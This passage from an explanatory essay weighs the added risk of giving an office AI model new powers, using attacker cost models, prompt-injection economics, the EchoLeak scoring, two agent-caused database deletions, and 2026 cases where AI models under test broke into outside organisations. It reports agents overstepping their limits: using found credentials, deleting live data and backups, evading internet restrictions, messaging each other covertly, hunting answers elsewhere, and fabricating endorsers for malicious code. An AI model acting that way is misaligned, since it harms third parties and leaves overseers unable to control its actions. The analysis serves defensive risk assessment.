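Attackers who break into a bank account must also get the money out. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves rely on "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and send it on in a form that the bank cannot recall. A mule can be used for one or two transfers before further ones start to bounce. Herley argues that the supply of mules, not passwords, limits this kind of theft, and notes reports that stolen bank credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account.

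A payment tool would probably weaken this protection. A thief who breaks into a mailbox today still has to turn that access into money. If the assistant pays invoices that arrive in the mailbox, the firm itself orders the payment from its usual account in the usual way, so the bank has less reason to be suspicious. The thief still needs an account to receive the money, but may have longer to empty it.

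### Attackers who keep using what works

Most of the cost of an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, comes before its first use. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, worked out what follows for people who attack large numbers of computers. An attacker with a working exploit has little reason to develop another until enough of the victims have fixed the flaw. In their model, the best time to bring in a new exploit is

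T* = (1/δ) × log(C/r − [δ/(λ + δ)] × M)

where C is the cost of developing it, r is the revenue from each compromised computer, λ is the rate at which people fix their computers, δ is the attacker's discount rate (a measure of impatience), and M is the number of computers that the new exploit would reach and the old one does not. Attackers wait longer when the new exploit is expensive and less long when it opens up many new victims. A second flaw in the same version of the same program opens up none, so M is zero and the model predicts that mass attackers will mostly leave it alone.

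Allodi and colleagues tested this on two million attacks that the security firm Symantec recorded on its customers' computers. Repeat attacks on the same flaw were the most common pattern in every type of software. The next attack on a computer became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days. The results for servers matched the predictions less closely.

Symantec's records also show that few flaws are attacked. Allodi and Massacci (2017), in *Attack Potential in Impact and Complexity*, found evidence of attacks on 1,277 of 49,599 publicly listed flaws, or less than 3%. More detailed records from 2009 to 2012 covered 408 flaws. Half of those drew no more than about 50 attacks each, while 86 drew more than 100,000 each.

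Attackers targeted harder-to-exploit flaws mainly when the reward was large. Flaws of medium difficulty and high impact made up 32.5% of flaws with recorded attacks but only 7.7% of all listed flaws. Flaws of the same difficulty but lower impact made up a smaller share of attacked flaws than of the full list. This is good evidence that attackers weigh effort against gain, although Symantec could record only the attacks that its software recognised.

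These findings support the "already vulnerable" argument in one way, since a new opening that duplicates an old one may attract nobody. They also mean that a trial period without a theft is weak evidence of safety, because attackers who take two years to change their methods may not yet have tried the payment tool. The data come from a time when skilled people needed a long time to write exploits. Allodi and colleagues point out that if the cost of a new exploit falls to zero, their model allows for an attacker who uses every available weakness, which is the attacker security engineers traditionally feared.

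### Three new routes to the firm's money

Suppose thieves can already take £10,000 from the office by an elaborate invoice fraud that costs them £2,000 to prepare. The payment tool might open any of three new routes. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Route | Cost | Gain | Lowest chance of success at which it pays | Expected profit at a 10% chance | Expected profit at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
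| Existing invoice fraud | £2,000 | £10,000 | 20% | −£1,000 | £1,000 |
| Cheap new route | £200 | £10,000 | 2% | £800 | £2,800 |
| Expensive new route, same gain | £5,000 | £10,000 | 50% | −£4,000 | −£2,000 |
| Expensive new route, larger gain | £5,000 | £100,000 | 5% | £5,000 | £25,000 |

The £200 route attracts thieves who could not make a profit before. Suppose ten thieves consider the firm each year, two skilled ones with a 30% chance of success and eight others with a 10% chance. If only the existing fraud is available, the two skilled thieves attack and the firm can expect 0.6 thefts a year. If the £200 route is also available, all ten attack and the firm can expect 1.4. The skilled thieves will also switch to the cheaper method, but this makes no difference to the firm unless they use the savings to attack more often.

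The £5,000 route to the same £10,000 adds no risk. A thief with a 60% chance of success would make £1,000 from it on average, but £4,000 from the existing fraud, and so has no reason to switch. In this case, people who say that the firm is already vulnerable are right.

The £100,000 route costs just as much, but each theft does ten times the damage. It also attracts a different kind of thief, because anyone who tries it has to be able to lose £5,000 seven times out of ten. A gang with that much money can spend weeks learning how this particular firm words its invoices, and a filter that stops mass mailings would probably not stop the gang.

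For attackers who want money, the "already vulnerable" argument therefore holds exactly when

U(new) ≤ U(old) or U(new) ≤ 0

for every attacker who might use the new route, where U is the expected profit, pG − C, and U(old) is the profit from that attacker's best existing route. The new route must either pay no better than the old one or not pay at all. This is stricter than saying that the firm has a weakness already, and it is easy to get wrong in several ways.

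Comparing routes only by cost can be misleading. In the table, a thief has the same chance of success by every route, but an assistant may be easier to fool than a clerk. If a thief has a 30% chance of fooling the clerk and a 90% chance of fooling the assistant, the £5,000 route through the assistant yields an expected profit of £4,000, while the £2,000 route through the clerk yields only £1,000.

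Attackers differ in their costs, so it is a mistake to think of a typical attacker. Florêncio and Herley note that these differences are why several methods of stealing the same passwords exist side by side. A thief who speaks poor English may find it nearly impossible to persuade a clerk by telephone but have no trouble writing instructions that mislead an AI model.

The routes must also lead to the same money, or a thief can profit from both.

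Finally, the comparison holds only while the old weakness lasts. If the firm trains its clerk and raises the cost of invoice fraud from £2,000 to £8,000, a thief with a 60% chance of success would expect to lose money and would give up if there were no payment tool. But the tool gives the thief a £5,000 route, which still has an expected profit of £1,000. A tool that added no risk when the manager granted it can therefore cancel much of the benefit of fixing the old weakness later.

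### What AI does to the costs

All of these costs are falling, some much faster than others. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, by Wei at Princeton, describes an experiment on an AI agent that solves practice hacking puzzles. With less than $36 of computing, the researchers raised the agent's success rate by more than 40% relative to its starting rate. They used simple methods, such as letting the agent try again, giving it more steps, rewriting its instructions after failures, and training it on its own successes. Rewriting the instructions showed the most potential.

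Wei argues that hacking suits this kind of improvement because attackers can clearly tell when they have succeeded. Retrying works best where failed attempts leave no trace. Staff may notice fifty strange emails in a real mailbox, but a thief can buy the same assistant, try thousands of emails on that copy, and send the firm only the one that worked.

AI can also do the per-victim work that used to make targeted attacks expensive. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skill who used an AI coding agent against 17 organisations in one month. The agent broke into networks, stole data and wrote customised ransom notes with demands of up to $500,000. The paper also lists better targeting and personalisation among the ways AI changes phishing.

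If one tailored attack in 100 makes money, an hour's work at $7.25 is profitable only against victims who would yield more than $725. If AI can do the same work for 10 cents, the threshold drops to $10. Spammers still won't personalize ordinary spam at that price, because by Herley's figures, making each email 4.5 times as effective would have earned less than $0.00003 more per message. The change is greatest for people and firms who would yield more than $10 but were not worth an hour of a criminal's time.

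Evidence from actual crime is less precise. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025) found in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* that criminals were already using AI on a large scale to deceive people, while most AI attacks on software had happened only in research. They cite increases of 135% in social engineering and 260% in voice phishing since ChatGPT came into use, although AI may not have caused all of that. The gap between the two kinds of attack has since narrowed. Jackson and colleagues describe a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Guo and colleagues expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, but think a coordinated effort could eventually reverse this.

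Cheaper attacks can either reduce or increase the risk that a new tool adds. Suppose AI lowers the cost of the existing invoice fraud from £2,000 to £500. The fraud is then profitable for anyone with more than a 5% chance of success, so all ten thieves in the earlier example would attack without the payment tool. The firm can expect 1.4 thefts a year whether or not the manager grants the tool, so the £200 route it opens adds nothing. The "already vulnerable" argument is now true because the firm is worse off. Against a pre-AI baseline, the tool would still appear to add 0.8 thefts a year.

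Suppose instead that the invoice fraud still costs £2,000 because it depends on telephone calls and forged company records, while AI lowers the cost of the route through the assistant from £5,000 to £300. That route was harmless at £5,000 because nobody would have chosen it. It is now profitable for anyone with more than a 3% chance of success, and the firm can expect 1.4 thefts a year instead of 0.6.

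So the manager needs to know which attacks AI makes easier, and by how much. Attacks that consist of writing text and testing it on a copy of the target are likely to get easier quickly. Following an employee through the front door is about as hard as it always was, so already having that weakness does little to justify adding one that a thief can exploit by email.

Theft may grow more slowly than attackers' costs fall, because more attackers would be sharing the same victims and AI does not obviously supply more money mules. However, a thief can move cryptocurrency without a mule.

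### A scoring rule for blockchain bridges

A blockchain bridge moves digital tokens from one blockchain, a shared record of transactions, to another. Many bridges lock the tokens on the first chain and issue equivalents on the second, so large sums build up in one place. *Hedge Funds on a Swamp* (Azad, Xu and colleagues, 2025) examines 43 attacks on bridges and proposes a rule for measuring how exposed a bridge is. The rule divides the expected damage of each attack route by the effort it takes, as in the older damage potential-effort ratio. It then counts the routes with a ratio above 1, rather than adding up the ratios.

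This is close to the attack condition. A ratio above 1 is equivalent to p × G > C if the expected damage equals the attacker's expected gain and both damage and effort are measured in pounds. The cut-off also excludes from the total any openings that nobody would use.

The rule works less well for the three new routes to the office's money. For a thief with a 30% chance of success, the ratios are 15 for the cheap route, 0.6 for the expensive route with the same gain, and 6 for the expensive route with the larger gain. The rule correctly excludes the route with a ratio of 0.6, but it gives the other two the same score of 1, although the expensive one does ten times as much damage per theft. For a thief with a 60% chance, the ratio for the expensive route with the same gain rises to 1.2, so the rule counts that route too, even though no thief would choose it while the £2,000 fraud is available.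 The rule counts any route that pays by itself, whereas the "already vulnerable" argument depends on whether a route pays better than the alternatives.

Two of the thefts that Azad and colleagues describe also challenge the test's assumptions. One was from the Ronin bridge, which released money when five of its nine validators, the parties who approved withdrawals, had signed. Attackers obtained five keys through social engineering and took about $624 million in two transactions, which nobody noticed for six days. Investigators now attribute the theft to North Korea's Lazarus Group. Even if the attack had cost $100 million, it would still have passed the test with a score of 1, the same as a route that barely covers its costs.

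The effort an attack takes can drop suddenly, as it did with the Nomad bridge. A mistake in the bridge's settings let anyone pose as a legitimate sender. Once the flaw became public, many people copied the attack with small transactions of their own, without having to discover the flaw themselves. A single estimate of effort cannot describe both the first thief and the copiers, and the manager should probably assume the lower estimate applies as soon as someone publishes an attack on the office's assistant.

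Damage and gain can also differ, since someone who destroys tokens does as much harm as a thief but gains nothing. Azad and colleagues also don't always estimate the effort. For the receiving side of a bridge, they add 1 for each program that handles the tokens and 1 for any custodian, which treats every component as worth attacking. The rule is better for quickly discarding hopeless routes than for measuring the remaining risk.

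### Spies and vandals

Florêncio and Herley say their model excludes attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who target one particular victim. Herley's later paper separates financial from non-financial attacks for the same reason. Getting into an account is enough for a vandal, but a thief still has to make money from it.

Herley discusses the journalist Matt Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and wiped several of his devices. Honan lost no money directly but thought the attackers could easily have gone on to his bank account. Herley thinks that is almost certainly wrong, because such access is hard to turn into money. But that difficulty did not protect Honan from having his devices wiped.

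An attacker who misuses a payment tool still has to receive and launder the money, which gives the firm some protection when it grants that tool. The firm has no such protection when the assistant can write to every customer, because someone with a grudge only needs to get an insulting message sent.

The attack condition still applies to such people in principle, but nobody can reliably estimate G. The manager can instead estimate C and ask who might want to harm the firm and has the means to do so. If an attack used to require weeks of skilled work and now takes one well-written email, a former employee may now be able to carry it out.

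State attackers may seek information or money. The Chinese campaign sought information, and a government may spend far more to get it than any criminal could earn from it. Lazarus took money from Ronin. A small firm may have little that interests a foreign government, but this is less certain if its customers include a defence contractor who trusts email from the firm's address.

### One flaw in thousands of firms

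Florêncio and Herley concluded that diversity protects people more than strength does, because a rare weakness is seldom worth exploiting. Office assistants are the opposite of diverse, since wording that fools one can fool every copy of the same product. If F is the cost of finding the wording, c the cost of sending it to one firm and N the number of firms, the attack pays when

N × p × G > F + N × c

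Suppose it costs £20,000 to find wording that tricks an AI assistant and a penny to send each email, and that each email has a 1% chance of stealing £500. An email to one firm earns the attacker an average of £5, so attacking a single firm would lose money. The attacker breaks even with about 4,000 firms and makes nearly £30,000 with 10,000. A firm's risk can therefore rise because other firms have bought the same assistant, even if it changes nothing itself. If AI lowered the cost of finding the wording to £200, the attacker would break even with about 40 firms.

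This seriously weakens the argument that the payment tool is justified because invoice fraud already exists. If that fraud takes individual work on each clerk, the firm may have escaped it so far because it was not worth an attacker's effort. The tool would expose the firm to an attack that takes no such work.

The weakness of mass attacks is that people notice them. A company that runs the assistant on its own servers might be able to block the wording for all its customers at once. Fixes for ordinary software can take longer. Allodi and colleagues cite a study in which a fix could take more than six months to reach 90% of vulnerable computers. A quick response leaves the attacker less time to recover the £20,000.

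The firm can also make itself unsuitable for a mass attack. Herley points out that any cost that grows with the number of victims makes such an attack hard to profit from. The manager could, for example, have the payment system reject any invoice without an order number from the firm's own records. If an attacker must spend £6 to find a valid number for each firm, and each firm is still worth only £5, the attack loses money however many firms use the assistant.

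## Harm from agents when nobody attacks

The payment tool can lose the firm money even if no thief tries to abuse it. The assistant might make a mistake, such as paying £8,400 on an invoice for £840. It might use more power than the task needs, such as by replacing a supplier's entire record when it only had to change a telephone number. Or it might act against instructions, such as by paying a £5,000 bill after the manager told it to ask about anything over £1,000. Checking each invoice for a valid order number would not prevent any of these.

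### How a bad decision becomes damage

The assistant can already misread an invoice. At present the error puts a wrong figure in a summary, and the clerk pays the right amount anyway because she works from the invoice itself. Once the assistant makes the payments, the same error moves money. Over a year,

expected loss from mistakes = n × e × (1 − c) × h

where n is the number of actions, e is the chance that any one of them is wrong, c is the chance that someone or something stops a wrong action in time, and h is the average loss from one that goes through. Suppose the firm pays 7,500 invoices a year, the assistant misreads one in 1,000, nobody checks, and each error costs £200 on average. The expected loss is £1,500, the figure assumed earlier for the assistant's own mistakes. A check that caught four errors in five would cut it to £300. The payment tool doesn't make the model any worse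 at reading invoices, but it removes the clerk who used to stand between a wrong figure and the bank.

Excess power mainly affects h, because a stronger tool can do more damage when something goes wrong. It also spreads the risk to jobs the manager didn't consider. The assistant still has the payment tool when someone asks it to get the printer working by Friday, and buying a new printer may look like the quickest solution.

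In an engineering article on a safeguard that screens agents' tool calls, Anthropic calls this *overeager behaviour*. The agent understands what the user wants and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find or deleting something it judged to be in the way. The assistant mentioned earlier, which removed another customer while booking gym classes, seems to have done this. Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appears to describe the same case, and says the agent hacked the gym's system. The security expert Bruce Schneier compared such behaviour to a genie granting a wish in a way nobody expected.

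An instruction such as "ask me before paying more than £1,000" goes into the model's input as text, which makes a forbidden payment less likely but still possible. A limit in the payment system would block any single payment above £1,000, but the assistant could still settle a £5,000 bill in five instalments of £1,000. So the manager has to count every action the tool allows, including forbidden ones, and weight each by the chance that the assistant takes it.

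### How many actions nobody can undo

Agents are getting more of these powers. Stein found that action tools' share of use rose from 27% to 65% overall, and from 21% to 71% among tools from registered companies. Most of the recent growth came from tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The number of public servers with a tool for making payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

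"Use" here means downloads, which Stein could match to only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers in the study. The study counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a browser server has ten tools that click and type and two that read, one download adds ten action uses and two perception uses, even if the agent only reads pages. A developer's test machine that downloads the server again every morning adds to the count each time. A bank's private payment tool is never counted. Stein warns that the figures may mostly show which tools developers are trying out, rather than which ones businesses rely on.

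A language model also sorted the tools by whether they perceive, reason or act. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Errors on that scale could easily move the 65% by several points. They are unlikely to have produced the whole rise, because the model would have had to make different mistakes about older tools than about newer ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gets closer to what agents do, because it samples tool calls instead of downloads. The researchers took 998,481 calls from the public interface through which other firms' software uses Claude, and had Claude classify each one:

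- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.

The human involvement figure is probably too high. The researchers checked Claude's labels by hand and found that those marking no human involvement were nearly always right, but some of those marking human involvement were wrong. Other errors could make estimates too high or too low, because Claude had no information about whether a customer's own software reviewed an action afterwards, or whether a trade was real or part of a test.

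Judging calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up over several steps. An agent might copy a folder to a new location, confirm that the copy exists, and delete the original. If the copy is incomplete, the sequence loses data even though the first two steps were harmless.

The 0.8% is an average over a mix of work that is not much like office work. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering. The sample also counts each call separately, so a coding agent that edits a file 200 times has 200 times the weight of an agent that sends one large payment.

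Even so, 0.8% of a large volume can be a lot of actions, about 8,000 in Anthropic's sample. Suppose the office assistant makes 100,000 tool calls a year, or 400 each working day. At 0.8%, 800 of them would be irreversible, and if one in 200 of those were wrong, the firm would have four mistakes a year that it couldn't undo. If the manager then lets the assistant write to customers and the irreversible share rises to 5%, the firm would have 25 such mistakes a year at the same error rate. The count alone doesn't determine how much harm to expect, because 24 of those mistakes might give a customer the wrong opening hours and one might send the whole customer list to a competitor.

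People also check less as they get used to an agent. Among users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed, and argues against rules requiring approval of every action.

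That argument has some merit, because approval can become a habit. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests, although most of those requests may have been sensible.

However, watching helps only if there is time to step in. A person can interrupt an agent halfway through rewriting a long document, but not one that has just made a payment in a single call. In Anthropic's data, humans are also involved in a smaller share of calls for complex work (67%) than for the simplest work (87%), although bad decisions are likely to be hardest to spot in complex work. The manager could reasonably let the assistant move meetings without asking but require approval for every payment.

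### Choosing a stronger tool than necessary

Parkinson and colleagues also cite a test of how often agents pick a tool with more privileges when one with fewer would do. Across 544 scenarios, six of the 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases.

The result concerns choices, not damage, and most of those choices might have ended well. It matters because a manager may grant a powerful tool assuming that the assistant will rarely use it. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 changes to supplier records a year. Five of them need a tool that can replace the whole record, and a weaker tool is enough for the rest. If the assistant also picks the stronger tool for 30% of the other 995, it will use it about 300 times instead of five. Whatever the chance of a serious error each time, the firm runs that risk about 60 times as often as the manager planned.

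Models may make such choices partly because they have little information about how much authority each option carries. Parkinson and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. The job takes two read-only tools, but a common type of access key gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can reach.

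They propose showing the agent a price. It would start with a small set of permissions and borrow others for a limited time, paying from a budget that refills. In their example, permission to read has a weight of 1, to write 3 and to administer 9. The price also rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination, by a multiplier of

1/(1 − φ)

where φ is the proportion of the combination the session has already reached. Under Meta's Rule of Two, a session with one of the three risky properties has a multiplier of 1.5, and one with two has a multiplier of 3. With all three the multiplier would be infinite, so the system refuses. Software outside the model's control enforces the budget.

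Nobody has yet tested how well this works, and Parkinson and colleagues point out that an agent has no inherent reason to save its budget. A manager who can withdraw the stronger tool and have the clerk make the five changes a year that need it doesn't have to rely on the agent to use its budget sparingly.

### Two deleted databases

Two well-documented accidents in 2026 involved both mistakes and excess power. DataTalks.Club runs free online courses. Its founder, Alexey Grigorev, explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* how he lost the course platform one evening in February.

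He was using Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud services and keeps a file recording which ones exist. To save perhaps $5–10 a month, Grigorev put the new site in the same setup as the course platform, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate. The accident then unfolded as follows:

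1. The record was on his old computer, so Terraform treated the existing services as missing and started to build duplicates.
2. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old record across so that the agent could compare the two. The agent replaced the current record with the old one, and he didn't notice.
4. The agent proposed using Terraform's command for deleting everything in the record, as a cleaner way to finish. That sounded logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

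The record now listed the real platform. The command deleted the platform's database, which held two and a half years of homework and projects and had 1,943,200 rows in one table. It also deleted the automatic backups. Amazon's staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours later.

A small setup mistake on a new laptop, which Fortune (2026) identified as the root cause, explains the duplicates, but in Grigorev's own account it was only one of the causes. He wrote that the incident was his fault because he had delegated the plan, apply and destroy commands to the agent, which "removed the last safety layer". If the agent had needed his review before running the destroy command, he might have been left with only some unwanted duplicates. He now runs every destructive command himself and keeps backups that Terraform does not control. In a later interview,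 Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he argued that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

The other accident happened on 24 April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 had deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to Railway, which hosted both. According to the AI Incident Database, the agent had been working on a task in a staging environment, a copy used for testing. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours. Some customers reportedly lost access to reservations and customer records.

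Accounts differ on how the agent got so much power. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* relays Crane's version, in which the agent hit a credential problem and tried to fix it using an access token it had found. The company had not realised that the token allowed deletion. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI*, the developer had given the agent access to the live system. In Crane's version nobody decided to grant the power, so a review of each requested tool would probably have missed it, though a search for credentials the agent could reach might have found it.

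They also differ on who was at fault. Crane blamed failures at two vendors, while readers on a FreeBSD forum asked why anyone would give an agent access to both the data and the backups. According to VPNCentral's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds*, Railway's founder said the request had gone through an old endpoint, which the company has since patched. Crane and Railway both later said the data had been recovered.

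The agent's reasons for acting are the least certain part of the account. Crane published its written "confession", in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed instead of checking. The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of such details because they came partly from the chatbot. A model asked to explain a disaster will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action.

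A tired engineer could have made either mistake, so these systems were already vulnerable to accidents. Both accidents were so serious because one set of permissions covered the data and its backups. This existing weakness makes a new power more dangerous, because an agent's mistake does far more damage when no backup is left to restore. Two publicly reported accidents can't establish how often agents delete databases, but they do give the manager a simple test for any tool that can edit the firm's records, which is whether the same credential can also delete the backups.

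### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had got into outside organisations' systems during tests of hacking ability. The best accounts come from the testers: OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). All three testers had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds figures from OpenAI's technical report, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) includes a statement by Meta.

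| Tester | Internet access | What resulted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not granted; the models got around the restriction | Agents ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. |
| Anthropic | Not intended; a misconfiguration left it open | Models gained unauthorised access in four incidents. The worst involved several hundred rows of one company's live data. |
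| AISI | Granted deliberately | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI found no resulting harm. |
| Meta | Not intended; an outside evaluator's misconfiguration left it open | A model broke into a third party's service. |

Google had three similar cases, which became public in September after the Wall Street Journal asked about them. Google said that its model had ended each intrusion once it determined that the target company was real, and that it had caused no harm (Willison, 2026).

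The incident at Hugging Face was the largest. OpenAI had given the models 898 difficult tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Agents stuck on those 198 began looking for answers elsewhere. They found a way to leave each other messages, which they were not supposed to be able to do, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were among the unsolved 198. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the outside service was unrelated to the task and that the action was arguably unauthorised, then went back to looking for a solution. Breaking into Hugging Face did not improve the agents' scores. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in only a week later.

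It is harder to say whether these incidents were mistakes. Anthropic's models had been falsely told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. In July the company concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. In September, after a longer investigation that found the fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

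The change is based partly on experiments in which researchers restarted the models partway through and altered what they saw. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to go ahead. Clearer signs that the target was real made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If the models had simply been mistaken about where they were, better information should have changed their behaviour more.

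In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates, partly because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

AISI's agents had not been told to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone, so they exceeded the scope of the task without breaking an explicit rule. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer rejected the code. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is less informative than it looks because some agents reused accounts and instructions that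 an earlier one had left behind. The task was also hard, and faulty instructions sometimes made it look impossible to complete without exceeding its scope.

These rates can't be applied to the office assistant, because the testers had told the models to hack something and had reduced the safeguards that customers normally get. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, and AISI found no clear sign of it outside testing. The tests are more useful to the manager as evidence of what agents may do with a power when they can't complete their task in the permitted way. An assistant would face a mild version of this problem if it were told to get a supplier paid by five o'clock and the approver had gone home.

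### Internet access and weak defences

Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. That is surely right, since a model with no connection cannot reach another company. Internet access therefore looks like the power that mattered, and the models' other abilities, such as writing and running code, look harmless without it.

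Someone could extend the "already vulnerable" argument to other people's computers and say that the victims were at fault. In Anthropic's first three incidents, the models got in through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords, and the two organisations that the company could reach had not noticed anything. Another intruder might have broken into such systems anyway.

The evidence only partly supports this argument. Some of the flaws at Hugging Face were previously unknown, so ordinary good practice might not have kept the agents out. AISI's defences held, although AISI says the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. For the organisations with weak passwords, the argument holds only if someone else broke in at about the same time and did the same damage, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone did.

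Such weaknesses can go unused for years because criminals ignore targets that are not worth the effort. This gives a small business with nothing worth stealing some protection. It does not protect the business from an agent that mistakes it for part of an exercise, since these agents were not trying to make money. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets because it could not reach the fictional one it had been given. Another attacked a company that happened to share a name with the invented firm in its exercise.

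As with the mailbox and the payment tool, the harm needed two things at once, an internet connection and a weakness at the other end. If many organisations are poorly defended, there is more reason to be careful about giving an agent open internet access. Access is also the only one of the two that the tester or the office manager controls, since OpenAI could not repair Hugging Face's software in advance and the office manager cannot choose better passwords for the firm's suppliers.

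OpenAI's case complicates this advice, because the company had withheld internet access and the agents got it anyway. They were allowed to use an internal service for installing software, and that service had its own internet connection. AISI, by contrast, had allowed open access after judging the risk acceptable with earlier models, but by its own account did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. A manager who gives the assistant a browser today, or a tool that runs on a machine with a browser, would have to repeat the assessment whenever the supplier replaces the model, even if the list of tools stays the same.

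## Cases in which a new connection made a compromise worse

A new connection can make a break-in more harmful even if it doesn't make break-ins more common. The term p′(h′ − h) in the earlier formula represents this added harm, where h is the harm from a mishap before the grant and h′ is the harm after it. Someone who tricks the office assistant today can put a false summary on the manager's screen. Once the assistant has the payment tool, the same trick could get them money. Security engineers have tried to score such differences, and several cases involving cars and AI assistants suggest how large they can be.

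### One flaw with two scores

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), owned by the non-profit FIRST, is the usual scale for rating the severity of software flaws, from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 includes a measure called scope, which changes when a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect something under a different security authority, meaning a separate mechanism that controls access. For example, if an email could trick the assistant into unlocking the front door, scope would change because the mail system and the door system each control their own access.

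A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows how much this matters to the score. The flaw, known as EchoLeak, let an outsider steal a firm's data by sending an email. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists the ratings Microsoft chose. An attacker could use the flaw over a network, with no special conditions, no login and no help from a user. Microsoft rated the loss of confidentiality high, the loss of integrity (unauthorised changes to data) low, and the loss of availability none. CVSS turns these ratings into two numbers:

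impact base = 1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.22)(1 − 0) = 0.6568

ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

The formula for the final score then depends on scope:

- **Unchanged:** 6.42 × 0.6568 + 3.887 = 8.10, which CVSS rounds up to 8.2.
- **Changed:** 1.08 × [7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ + 3.887] = 9.29, which rounds up to 9.3.

Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3, which is critical (9.0 or above), because it judged that scope had changed. The US government's vulnerability database lists the same flaw at 7.5, with scope unchanged and no loss of integrity. Scope accounts for 1.1 points of the gap and integrity for the other 0.7. Both views of scope are defensible. Copilot reads files with the permissions of the employee using it, so it arguably never left that employee's area of authority.

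Scope is also a yes-or-no measure, so a flaw that reaches one extra system is rated the same as one that reaches a thousand. And it adds little to a score that is already high. If EchoLeak had caused a high loss of all three kinds, it would have scored 9.8 with scope unchanged and 10.0 with scope changed. The increase is small only because the scale stops at 10, so it doesn't show that a new connection hardly matters once a system has a terrible flaw.

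### What replaced scope, and how AIVSS scores agents

CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, dropped the scope measure. According to the security company Tenable, people had found it confusing and hard to measure. An assessor now rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, once for the system with the flaw and once for any "subsequent systems" the attacker can reach through it. For the office, the two sets of ratings would at least separate harm to the assistant from harm to the bank account.

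Version 4.0 also lets an assessor record whether attackers can automate an attack and how well the system recovers afterwards. FIRST (2023) says these supplemental measures do not change the final score. A flaw that destroys files that have good backups can therefore score the same as one that destroys files that have none.

OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used guidance on software security, has built a scoring system for AI agents on top of CVSS 4.0. Its name is AIVSS, and version 0.8 appeared in March 2026. OWASP starts from the CVSS base score, B, and adds an amount that depends on the agent:

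uplift = (10 − B) × (F/10) × T

AIVSS = (B + uplift) × M

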